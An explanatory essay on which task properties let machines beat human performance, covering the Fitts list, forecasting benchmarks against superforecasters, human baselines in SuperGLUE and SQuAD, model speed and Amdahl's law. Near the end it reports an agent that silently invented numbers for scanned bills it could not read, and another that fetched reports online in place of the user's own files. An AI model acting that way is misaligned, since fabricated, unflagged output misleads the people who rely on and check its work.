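# Task properties that let machines exceed human performance, and how far they apply to language models

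## The properties that favour machines, and how a language model works

Machines do well at many tasks that people find hard and badly at many that people find easy, a pattern robotics researchers call Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University. Most people need a minute or more with pencil and paper to multiply two four-digit numbers, while a calculator gives the exact product at once. Children learn to fold laundry without much trouble, but robots are still slow at it. In December 2026 Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* described a machine from the French startup Gobano Robotics that spent an 18-hour shift folding white towels in an industrial laundry. It succeeded 99.5% of the time, but at only 68% of a human worker's throughput.

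Whether a machine can outperform people depends partly on the task. *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (Fung, 2026) compares doing laundry with running the 100 metres. At a competition in Beijing, the robot Tiangong Ultra ran that distance in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. The track is predictable and the finish line doesn't change shape, but a shirt may be inside out, with one sleeve under another garment, and lifting a corner moves the rest. No robot system yet handles the whole laundry process reliably.

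Exceeding human performance (many writers say "superhuman") means scoring better than a stated group of people on a stated task under stated conditions. The measured score of those people is the human baseline. The result can depend on the conditions, such as working hours. Gobano's robot works at 68% of a laundry worker's rate, but in 18 hours it does about 12 hours of human work, which is more than one worker does in an eight-hour shift.

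### The Fitts list and its critics

The best-known attempt to say in general what machines do better than people comes from air traffic control. Ten psychologists planning research for the American authorities had to guess which jobs people would keep as equipment improved. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), lists 11 statements, six in favour of people and five in favour of machines. Engineers call them the Fitts list, after the report's editor, Paul Fitts of Ohio State University.

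| People ahead of the machines of 1951 | The machines of 1951 ahead of people |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly to a signal; applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and changing procedure | Holding information briefly, then erasing all of it |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
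| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

Measurements supported some of these statements. The human eye can detect a match flaring 15 miles away on a dark night. In one flight experiment, investigators blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then uncovered their eyes and asked them to level the aircraft. Pilots who saw only their instruments took 1.55 seconds on average to begin a movement, far longer than an automatic pilot needs. Other statements were closer to informed opinion, as Fitts and colleagues admitted. They called judgement a "nebulous" ability. They could report only that nobody had built a machine capable of induction, which means forming general principles from masses of observations. They also warned that they could not foresee what later machines would do.

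The most obvious objection is that the list is out of date. In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) put the 11 statements to 249 engineering master's students and 2,948 online respondents from 103 countries. The respondents considered present-day machines better than people at detection, perception and long-term memory, where the 1951 list had people ahead. A survey of opinion is weaker evidence than a test of the machines. Still, all three reversals were in abilities the list had credited to people, as one would expect. The advantages it gave machines rest on the speed of electronics and on freedom from boredom, which engineers could only improve, while many of those it gave people recorded what nobody had yet managed to build.

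A deeper objection is to comparing people and machines one function at a time, as if either could simply replace the other. *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym* (Hoffman, Feltovich and colleagues, 2002) offers instead an "un-Fitts list" of what people and machines need from each other. Machines have little sensitivity to context beyond the categories their designers built in, so they need people to keep them matched to a changing world. People build machines to stay informed about events they cannot observe directly. Sidney Dekker and David Woods, also in 2002, rejected the whole exercise of dividing functions between people and machines. They argued that when a machine takes over a function, the people around it develop new strengths and weaknesses that nobody planned.

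de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list by treating it as a scientific theory and not as a design manual. They judge it by six criteria, among them plausibility, simplicity and how well it generalises, and they find that it captures the main regularity of automation: engineers hand a function over when the machine does it better. They add that the critics had overlooked much of the 1951 report. Its authors had already warned that a pilot who leans on the autopilot may lose some skill at manual flying, and that people make poor monitors of automatic equipment. Fitts himself was less generous in 1962, when he called the attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

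The defence holds for the list as a rough description of what engineers automate, but not for the statements that have since become false. The complaint about comparing functions in isolation is strongest for whole jobs, where one person's tasks depend on each other. For a single task with a score, an isolated comparison is the right way to answer the question.

### Later lists, and six properties

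The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a longer list, of ten advantages that future digital minds would have over biological ones. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage. Five of the advantages come from hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs about two billion cycles a second, which is seven orders of magnitude faster. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while optical links carry them at the speed of light. A computer can be as large as a warehouse. It can hold far more in working memory than the four or five items that a person manages. It also runs without fatigue on parts more reliable than neurons, and its owners can attach as many sensors as they want.

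The other five advantages come from software. Engineers can edit a program and run as many copies as their hardware allows. The copies can share one goal and pass on new skills by swapping data files, whereas each human learner has to start from the beginning. Engineers can also add specialised modules for fields such as programming, for which people have no evolved machinery comparable to what they have for vision.

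Bostrom's hardware figures describe components, so they are a poor guide to how fast a machine completes a mental task, which may take billions of operations. Bostrom also noted that the brain's total computing power still compared well with that of the computers of the time.

*Where AI Provides Value*, a June 2025 essay on Schneier on Security by the security expert Bruce Schneier with Nathan Sanders, sorts the advantages of existing systems into speed, scale, scope and sophistication. Speed matters in sharpening video, because people can sharpen a blurry image well but far too slowly to do it for every frame. Scale matters in advertising, where a team can judge which viewers will respond to an advertisement, but only software can decide on bids thousands of times a second across the whole internet. Scope means breadth of ability. A specialist may write better code or verse than ChatGPT,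 but no single person could beat it at everything it does. Sophistication means taking account of more interacting factors than a person can trace, as AlphaFold2 does when it predicts a protein's shape with a model of 93 million parameters.

Schneier and Sanders ask where AI is worth using, which is a different question from where it outperforms people. In their view, an adequate system can be worth having if it is fast enough, but a system can be useless if slowness was not the problem. Their example is automatic suggestions for text messages, which save almost no time and make the message insincere.

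Some of the advantages on these lists belong to the machine whatever it is doing, such as a common goal among copies. Setting those aside leaves six properties of tasks that can decide the result in a machine's favour:

- Speed: the answer is worth more if it comes sooner, or the work divides among many copies running at once.
- Memory: success depends on having a very large body of facts or text to hand.
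- Precision, which counts when the same kind of step has to come out right hundreds or thousands of times.
- Sensing: the evidence is there, but too faint for human senses or outside their range.
- Exhaustive search: a machine can go through the possible answers and test each one, so that persistence replaces insight.
- Cheap practice, where a machine can attempt the task far more often than any person could in a lifetime and get a score each time.

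The 1951 list by Fitts and colleagues does not include the ability to practise with little time or effort. They assumed that a machine would attempt only the kinds of solution its designer had planned for, which was true of the equipment they knew. Machines that learn, including language models, can attempt other kinds.

### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers set the weights by training the network to predict the next token in a text. A token is often a whole word, but it can also be part of a word or a few digits of a number. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A simple program then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, so a 300-word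 answer takes several hundred rounds. Because of this random selection, called sampling, a second attempt at the same question can end differently from the first.

The weights get most of their content in pretraining, which Bowman (2023) compares to autocomplete in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*. The network predicts each next word in a text, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable in similar contexts. Over a very large body of text, these adjustments leave the model with grammar, facts and some ability to reason, none of which programmers write in as rules. This process is close to what the psychologists of 1951 meant by induction.

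A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may respond to an instruction by adding more text in the same vein instead of carrying it out. Developers therefore train it further to match good responses that people have written. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a person or a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. In Bowman's account the scores come from human preferences. Where a program can check the answer, it can supply the scores instead, and the model can then practise with very little human labour.

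After training, the model draws on its weights, which stay fixed while people use it, and on the text it is working with, meaning the question, any accompanying documents, and the answer so far. The context window is the maximum amount of this text the model can take into account at once, and text outside it does not affect the answer.

Developers can also connect a model to tools such as web search or a calculator. The model produces a request, and ordinary software carries it out and places the result in the context window, where it influences the next tokens. An agent is a language model that uses tools and acts on the results in a loop until the task is finished.

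A language model can make arithmetic mistakes even though it runs on a computer that multiplies exactly. A processor's multiplication circuits return 43,665,408 for 4,738 × 9,216 every time. The same processor performs billions of exact multiplications to run a language model, but these involve the model's weights, not the user's two numbers. The model receives those numbers as tokens and computes probabilities for the tokens of the product. It cannot rely on having seen the answer in training, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers and about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers. It therefore needs a procedure learned in training, which can produce errors, most easily in the middle digits, because they depend on carries from many others. Writing out the intermediate steps helps a great deal. Calling a calculator gives the exact product if the model copies the two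 numbers correctly into the request.

Computers can also store text exactly, so a file contains the same bytes each time a program opens it. A language model's weights are numbers adjusted during training, not a stored copy of the training text. The model may reproduce word for word a passage that appeared thousands of times, but it may alter a fact that appeared once or replace it with something that merely sounds right.

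### Why imitation does not set a ceiling

Bowman gives two reasons why a language model can exceed the ability of the people whose writing it was pretrained to predict. The first is that it trains on far more text than any person could read, which gives it more to memorise and combine. For example, its training text can include both chemistry papers and the case law of several countries, and no chemist has read both.

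The second reason is that models are trained further by reinforcement. Learning from scores requires only a person or program that can tell a better attempt from a worse one, whereas imitation requires someone to demonstrate the behaviour, and recognising a good answer is often easier than producing it. Bowman points to Go, where similar methods had already produced a program that beat the best human players. Imitation itself may also bring some gain, since a model that gives its most probable answer can leave out the scattered mistakes of individual writers.

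Bowman's 2023 evidence was uneven. Language models appeared to be much better than people at guessing the next word of a text, but people hardly ever practise that task and no job consists of it. People had also taught models some simple tasks that the models then did more accurately than their teachers, which bears more directly on the argument. GPT-4, OpenAI's model of that year, outscored qualified people on many graduate and professional exams. These results came closest to what people usually mean by ability, but exams have a top mark, which limits how far a model can outscore people.

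## How much room a task leaves above human performance

A task's headroom is the gap between the best human score and the best possible score. If the best candidate on an exam scores 97 out of 100, the headroom is three marks. When the headroom is zero, a machine cannot outscore the best person, however fast it is or however much memory it has, although it may reach the same score sooner or more cheaply.

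Noughts and crosses leaves no room above human performance. An adult can learn to play it perfectly in an afternoon, and two perfect players always draw, so even a computer that has memorised every position can only draw against a careful person. Chess leaves a lot of room, since the strongest programs are rated near 3,700 and the best human player about 2,840, and nobody knows how much higher perfect play would rate.

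For some tasks the right answer is whatever people say it is. Suppose researchers label film reviews as friendly or hostile by the majority vote of five readers. The majority scores 100% by definition, so no machine can exceed it, but a machine can still beat a single reader. If a typical reader agrees with the majority 90% of the time and a program agrees 95% of the time, the program predicts the group's verdict better than that reader does. If the program detected something in a review that all five readers had missed, and gave a different answer because of it, that answer would be marked wrong.

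How much room a task leaves also depends on what is measured. A program can't win more games of noughts and crosses against careful players than a person can, but it can play them much faster.

### The noise ceiling in forecasting

Chance can also limit a score. No amount of skill lets anyone call a fair coin correctly more than half the time on average. The best average score that chance allows is called the noise ceiling. Guessing the next word of a text has a noise ceiling because the writer could often have chosen several words. Forecasting political and economic events has one too.

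Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score. Take a forecast f, which is a probability between 0 and 1, and an outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is (f − o)², averaged over all the questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% costs 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Now suppose the event really has probability p, given everything anyone could know beforehand. The average score for a forecast f is then

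p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster controls only the last term, which vanishes when f equals p. Forecasters therefore get their best expected score only by reporting what they actually believe. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) uses the technical term for this property, "strictly proper". The other term, p(1 − p), reflects chance. It is 0.25 for a coin toss, 0.21 for an event with a 70% probability, and just under 0.01 for one with a 99% probability.

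A forecasting score means little unless we know how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of asking whether the sun will rise tomorrow, where even a perfect record is unimpressive, and concludes that we can only compare forecasters with each other. Nobody knows the true probabilities for an election or a company's sales, so nobody knows how much room remains above the best human forecasters.

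The formula also explains why good forecasters are hard to tell apart. Someone who says 60% when the true chance is 70% scores only 0.01 worse per question, on average, than someone who says 70%. But the difference between their scores on any one question changes by 0.20 depending on whether the event happens, so it takes about 340 such questions before the better forecaster's expected lead is twice its standard error.

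### Language models against expert forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test in which AI systems estimate the probabilities of future events. It compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Since March 2026, ForecastBench has ranked entrants by the Brier Index. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines this index as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100.

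A forecaster's index can be far below the percentage of questions they get right. Someone who gives 51% to everything that happens and 49% to everything that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time and scores 51. On a large set of events that each had a 70% chance, even a forecaster who knew the exact odds would score only about 54. Kučinskas and colleagues called the index strictly proper, but after a reader objected, the Forecasting Research Institute conceded that this doesn't follow, because the index is a nonlinear transformation of the Brier score. The index and the Brier score still rank forecasters in the same order.

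Language models closed most of their gap with superforecasters within a year. In October 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). In March 2026 the superforecasters still led, with an index of 70.6 to the best AI systems' 67.9. By July several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best of them, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current news and combines the forecasts of several language models. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The figure was 14% to 16%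 for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results don't prove that the systems match the superforecasters, and the institute said only that parity was likely.

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices, where looking up past frequencies helps a great deal. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites and more often require judgement about one-off events. Cassi's system has moved ahead of the superforecasters on the market questions. It led by 76.6 to 75.6 on 11 August, according to the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*.

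Dominus also found that much of both scores came from the markets. ForecastBench supplies the market's price for each of these questions, taken ten days before the forecasts are due, and a forecaster who copied that price would have scored 70.93. Of 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse than that. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. The superforecasters saw the price too, so it gave neither side an unfair advantage. The price reflects the judgement of many human traders, and the best forecasters on either side scored only about five points higher than the price alone.

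The age of the human scores is a bigger problem. Thirty-nine superforecasters made a single set of forecasts on 21 July 2024, and the institute uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with models that answer different, later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these people worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams consistently outperform individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also warns that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time. It has announced a new human round for autumn 2026.

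Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, avoids this problem by having ten of its professional forecasters, called Pros, answer the same new questions as the AI bots in each tournament. It combines the Pros' forecasts into one, does the same for ten leading bots, and compares the two. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score per question against the Pros |
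|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last row comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026). The Pros' lead is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Among individuals, Pros still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Bots have done better in the seasonal Metaculus Cup, another Metaculus contest, which hundreds of forecasters enter. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI won it for the first time in September 2026, with other AIs second and fifth.

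The best AI systems and the best human forecasters are about equal on questions that resolve within a few months. They might both be close to the noise ceiling or both far below it, and the scores don't show which.

### What a claim of exceeding people has to specify

Whether a machine has exceeded people depends first on which people it is compared with. By October 2025 the best language models had overtaken the general public on ForecastBench, but superforecasters still led. The median public forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. It also depends on whether the people worked alone or had their answers combined, since a group's median forecast is often better than most of its members' forecasts.

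Comparisons with human performance also depend on time and money. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which paid online workers average around 64%. It made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, costing about $3,000 per puzzle, while a person would solve one for about $5. The model could solve such puzzles, but at that price nobody would have used it in place of a person.

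A fair comparison also gives the model and the humans the same information and the same statistical adjustments. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an earlier claim that a language model had beaten a human crowd on 177 past Metaculus questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952 (lower is better). The model's developers had statistically rescaled its probabilities but not the crowd's. Without the rescaling, the model scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Some of the articles the model retrieved may also have been published after the forecast dates and revealed the outcomes.

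Finally, a claim has to specify whether it concerns the average or the worst case. Metaculus reported that the Pros beat the bots on 64% of the shared questions in the spring tournament, but the average was nearly even because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Averages can also hide faults that matter in use. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* points out that an overconfident forecaster can get a good Brier score by separating likely events from unlikely ones. Anyone who weighs that forecaster's probabilities against costs, however, will make bad decisions. The strongest Go programs beat every human professional but lose reliably to certain odd tactics that would not fool a person.

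### How SuperGLUE and SQuAD measured people

Language researchers announced superhuman results years before anyone compared chatbots with superforecasters, and they often left these details out. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined two well-known benchmarks, SuperGLUE and SQuAD. SuperGLUE consists of ten tests of English understanding. The leading systems of the time, which their developers had trained for such tests, beat the human baseline on six. The table shows five of the ten tests, including one on which people scored higher.

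| SuperGLUE test | People | Best system | How researchers measured people |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | 89.0 | 92.4 | 100 questions, about 3% of the test set |
| MultiRC: questions that need several sentences | 81.8 | 89.6 | Four people, all 166 items, pay unknown |
| ReCoRD: filling a gap in a news story | 91.7 | 96.4 | 2,257 online workers at $3.60 an hour |
| RTE: whether one sentence follows from another | 93.6 | 96.0 | 500 of 3,000 items, majority of five people |
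| WiC: whether a word has the same meaning twice | 80.0 | 77.7 | 300 of 1,400 items, average of individuals |

On two other tests, COPA and WSC, the people scored 100%, so no system could have beaten them.

Some of the systems' leads over humans are doubtful because the human baselines rest on small samples. The human score on BoolQ comes from only 100 questions and has a standard error of about three points, so a different sample could have erased the best system's 3.4-point lead. The baselines also measure different kinds of human performance, since some use a majority vote of five people, which removes individual slips, and others use an average of individuals, which leaves them in.

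Low pay may have lowered the human scores too. Declerck and colleagues suggest that pay of $3.60 an hour could help explain the large gap on ReCoRD. They also suggest that pay might explain why people got 18.2% of MultiRC wrong, though the rate for that task is unknown. They didn't test this by paying another group more, so it is only a plausible guess.

Some of the reference answers were wrong. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, and the question is whether washing your hair with it is bad. The answer key lists "true", so a careful reader who answers "false" is marked wrong. A system can sometimes give the listed answer because it can learn accidental patterns shared by the training and test questions, including mistakes in the answer key.

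SQuAD asks readers to select the words in a Wikipedia passage that answer a question. For its first version, the researchers collected at least three people's answers to each question, treated one as the human attempt and scored it against the others. If one person selects "Paris" and another "the city of Paris", both have understood, but their answers don't match exactly. The researchers paid workers $9 an hour and advised them to answer five questions in two minutes. The best systems beat this baseline by 8.3 points on exact matches. This shows that they had become better than a hurried worker at predicting which words other workers would select, but it is weak evidence that they read better than people do.

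### Human baselines in 2025 and 2026

Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament avoided most of these faults. Both teams answered the same 99 questions, and the human forecasters had proven skill. Metaculus hid their forecasts so that bots could not copy them. It picked the ten bots by their results on other questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the shared ones. It also published a 95% confidence interval, from −4.87 to 2.37, around the bots' score of −1.25. But 99 questions are too few to separate two teams this close.

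Free-form reasoning is harder to grade than a forecast whose outcome is known, which is one reason so many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) presents a benchmark based on the tabletop detective game of that name. People and models receive evidence in stages and answer open questions in their own words. An automatic grader marks the answers, and Leelawat and Griffin checked its marks against those of human assessors.

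Over nine months of 2025, models rose from the bottom quarter of the human group to about the top 5%. About half of the gain came gradually over successive releases, and the rest came in one jump with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. The cases ran from 1,900 to 4,000 words, and models did worse on the longer ones. Reasoning models had an advantage early in a case, when there was little evidence.

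Ranking a machine within a group of people shows how many of them still outscore it, which a single human average does not show. The ranking depends on who is in the group. A model in the top 5% here has outscored most of the people who tried the puzzles, but those people may not be representative of working detectives.

### When no person can check the answers

People who set exams usually know the answers, but as systems improve, the systems will give more answers that nobody can judge at the time. This already happens in forecasting. When a bot gives a 30% chance of a recession, no expert can say whether 30% is right. The tester can only wait for the outcomes of many forecasts and check whether events given a chance near 30% happen about 30% of the time.

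Testers can shorten the wait for outcomes by using past events. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* dates each question before an event whose outcome is now known. The date has to fall after the model's training data ends, because testers can't remove what the model has already learned. They also have to keep news from after that date out of the model's searches.

Betting markets offer a check that needs no judge. The company FutureSearch bets on the exchange Kalshi wherever its AI's probability differs from the market's, and its $100,000 portfolio grew by 6% between June and September 2026. A profit over one summer can easily be luck, so this check needs a long record too.

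For computer programs and mathematical proofs, software can often check an answer that would take a person months to verify. When no such checker exists and the outcome isn't known yet, testers can still check whether a system's answers are consistent with one another. For example, the probability that a government falls by June can't be lower than the probability that it falls by March. A system that breaks this rule has made at least one mistake, and the tester can detect it without knowing anything about the government. Following the rule is much weaker evidence of accuracy, since a forecaster who always says 50% never breaks it.

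Conditional questions are harder because part of the answer can never be observed. For example, someone may ask how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Whether the Democrats win or lose, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. A tester can score the forecasts whose conditions came true, but has to assume that the system is equally good on the rest. Success on ordinary questions is not a reliable guide to success on conditional ones either. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found in about late 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and in November 2026 experts still thought the systems were weaker on them than the top superforecasters.

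## Speed and the use of many copies at once

A machine whose answers are only as good as a person's can still outperform that person by answering sooner, or by running as a thousand copies that share the work. "Fast" here refers to three separate abilities, and a machine can have one without the others.

Reaction time is the delay between an event and the start of the response. It decides the result when a slow response would come too late, as when a gust tips a drone. The speed of one line of thought is the rate at which a system completes steps that depend on each other. It matters when a bank's payment system fails and the engineers can't choose their next test until they see the result of the last one. The number of copies determines how much separate work gets done in an hour. A law firm with 20,000 emails to read before Monday would benefit more from having many readers than from having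 fast ones.

### Reaction time

The 1951 list by Fitts and colleagues put machines ahead of people at responding quickly to a signal. This is still true of an automatic pilot, but mostly not of language models. According to *Ultra Instinct*, a 2025 essay by a robotics engineer at 1X, a large model needs about half a second to produce its first token, and a smaller one needs 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. That allows one or two decisions a second in most cases. People in conversation respond to each other 5 to 10 times a second, and they decide where to look and where to put their hands and feet about 10 times a second. The voice assistants of 2025 took between half a second and a second to start replying after the user stopped talking, which is long enough to make people talk over them.

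Part of the delay comes from processing the input, which a model has to finish before it can produce the first token of a reply. A long conversation or a stream of video makes that input large.

Very fast reactions can make up for a lack of intelligence. The essayist Gwern, in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, gives the example of a robot hand that plays rock-paper-scissors with a high-speed camera. It detects the shape the opponent's fingers are starting to make and forms the winning one in time, so it can win every round without any strategy. In high-frequency trading, a firm that is a nanosecond faster may get most of the trades. Both systems use narrow programs that run on dedicated equipment. A language model could write such a program but is far too slow to replace it.

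### How fast models produce text

Engineers measure a model's writing speed in tokens per second, and a token averages about three-quarters of an English word. Ege Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, estimated that a leading model running on the chips of the time could extend a single text by about 50 tokens a second. A year or so later, Gwern cited a demonstration in which Cerebras chips ran a Meta Llama model with 70 billion weights at 1,500 tokens a second.

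| Activity | Approximate words per minute |
|---|---|
| A person typing quickly | 60 |
| A person speaking in conversation | 150 |
| An adult reading silently | 240 |
| A language model at 50 tokens a second | 2,250 |
| A language model at 1,500 tokens a second | 67,500 |

Erdil described 50 tokens a second as not far from human reading speed, but by these figures it is about nine times as fast. Generating text faster than people can read does little for someone who has to read every word. It still helps when software uses the output, or when the model works through a problem at length before it answers. For example, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take more than three minutes at 50 tokens a second and under seven seconds at 1,500.

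Comparing words per minute also overstates the model's speed advantage, because writing is only part of the work. A programmer can type 60 words a minute but spends most of the day deciding what to type.

### Why clock speed is a poor guide

Bostrom compares processor clock speeds with neuron firing rates and finds that processors are about ten million times faster. Erdil explains why the advantage in output speed is much smaller. Most language models run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel and run at about a billion cycles a second, but every useful step takes more than one cycle. Reading a number from the chip's nearest shared memory takes about 30 cycles, and reading one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350.

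A language model's basic operation is multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Nvidia's A100 chip takes about 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest such multiplication, and about 100 microseconds for one large enough to make full use of its circuits. Erdil assumed a model with about 100 layers, each of which needs at least two multiplications in a row. One token then takes at least 200 × 100 microseconds, or 20 milliseconds (about 20 million clock cycles), which gives the figure of 50 tokens a second.

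In those 20 milliseconds the chip can also work on many other users' requests, so its total output is far higher than 50 tokens a second. But this doesn't speed up any single request, because the model must compute each token before the next.

Erdil's conclusion that there was no meaningful sense in which the models of 2024 thought faster than people goes too far for tasks that both can do, such as writing a routine letter, which a model finishes in seconds. But his argument does show that the size of the lead depends on the task. A commenter on the post noted that computers multiply integers at least ten billion times as fast as people do. A model at 50 tokens a second writes only about 38 times as fast as a quick typist, based on the figures in the table above.

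Better answers usually take longer. A larger model has more weights, so each token needs more arithmetic, and extra layers must run one after another. OpenAI's GPT-4 was slower per token than the weaker GPT-3.5 for this reason. Developers can speed a model up by removing layers, but this tends to make its answers worse. Models that reason before answering also generate more tokens, which adds delay.

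Speed is better compared by how long a machine and a person each take to reach an answer of the same quality. In 1997 a chess program on a home computer needed far more time than the best human players to match them. IBM's Deep Blue matched them at match speed, but it ran on a supercomputer.

### The case for much faster models

Gwern argues that current speeds are far below the limit, and that nothing in physics makes the speed of human thought a natural one for intelligence. A Cerebras demonstration finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds, about 20 times as fast as the system it was compared with. Gwern guesses that the same task could take about 10 milliseconds.

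Engineers could speed up language models by designing a programming language that needs fewer tokens, shortening the model's reasoning, or running several short lines of reasoning at once and keeping the best. They could also train smaller models to imitate larger ones, and build chips with one model's weights fixed in the circuits. A system could prepare replies to a user's likely answers while it waits for the real one.

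The 10-millisecond estimate is speculative, because nobody has combined all these methods and some of them give up quality for speed. Gwern also doubts that anyone needs complicated programs that quickly. Still, the Cerebras result was already 30 times Erdil's figure of 50 tokens a second, although Llama was smaller than the leading models. That figure described the chips and methods of 2024, not a lasting limit. Erdil's point about clock speed still holds, since even at 1,500 tokens a second, a chip with a billion clock ticks a second uses more than 600,000 of them on each token.

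### The limit on total speed-up

Even an infinitely fast model would not finish most jobs instantly. Suppose a job takes a person one unit of time, and a share f of that time goes on things the model cannot hurry, such as waiting for a delivery. The remaining share, 1 − f, is work that the model does s times as fast. The job now takes f + (1 − f)/s, so the total speed-up is

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

If a fraction f of a job takes as long as before and a model does the rest s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/(f + (1 − f)/s). As s grows, this factor approaches 1/f. With f = 0.3, even an infinitely fast model would finish the job only about 3.3 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to show the limits of adding processors to a computer.

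| Share of the time the model cannot hurry | Model 10 times as fast | Model 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When f is 30%, a model 100 times as fast as a person saves little time over one 10 times as fast, because most of the remaining time is waiting.

Laboratory testing limits how much a project gains from faster design. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes how two Claude models designed binders, small proteins that latch onto a chosen target, as many drugs do. A specialist has historically needed weeks or months to design binders for one target. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, one version of the test gave the models 48 hours and up to 12,500 hours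 of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. Making the proteins and measuring whether they bind still takes weeks. If design took eight weeks by hand and testing took four, cutting design to two days would make the whole project 2.8 times as fast.

A better model can also reduce the amount of laboratory work needed, even though it cannot speed that work up. Between 22% and 35% of Claude's protein designs bound to their targets, compared with a typical 10% to 15%, so a laboratory would have to make fewer proteins to get one that works.

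Waiting for software tools and people also slows an agent down. An agent that runs a two-hour simulation waits two hours for the result, and one that asks a manager for permission waits until the manager next looks at the message. The most common delay may be human review, because someone has to check the result before relying on it.

### Agents and people on the same office tasks

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) measured how fast agents are and how hard it is to check their work. The researchers designed or selected 16 computer tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and hired three qualified freelancers for each. The freelancers could use any software they liked. Four agent systems did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands with two different language models. Programs scored the work at several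 checkpoints.

On the tasks that both agents and freelancers completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while running the OpenHands agent cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower. Because the speed comparison excludes failures, it covers tasks that suited agents.

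Some failures were hard to spot. One agent could not read the numbers on scanned bills, so it made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Another had trouble reading the company reports its user had supplied and went looking for reports online instead.

This makes checking a large part of the total time. If a person has to spend 20% of the original working time checking the result, an agent that is 8.5 times as fast makes the whole task only about three times as fast. Among the freelancers Wang and colleagues studied, those who used AI for one step of a task worked 24.3% faster than those without it, while those who handed over the whole task worked 17.7% slower, partly because they spent so long checking and debugging. The evidence for the slowdown is weak, because the study's percentages imply that only about three of the 48 freelance sessions involved handing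 over the whole task, and Wang and colleagues suspect that less skilled workers were more likely to do it.

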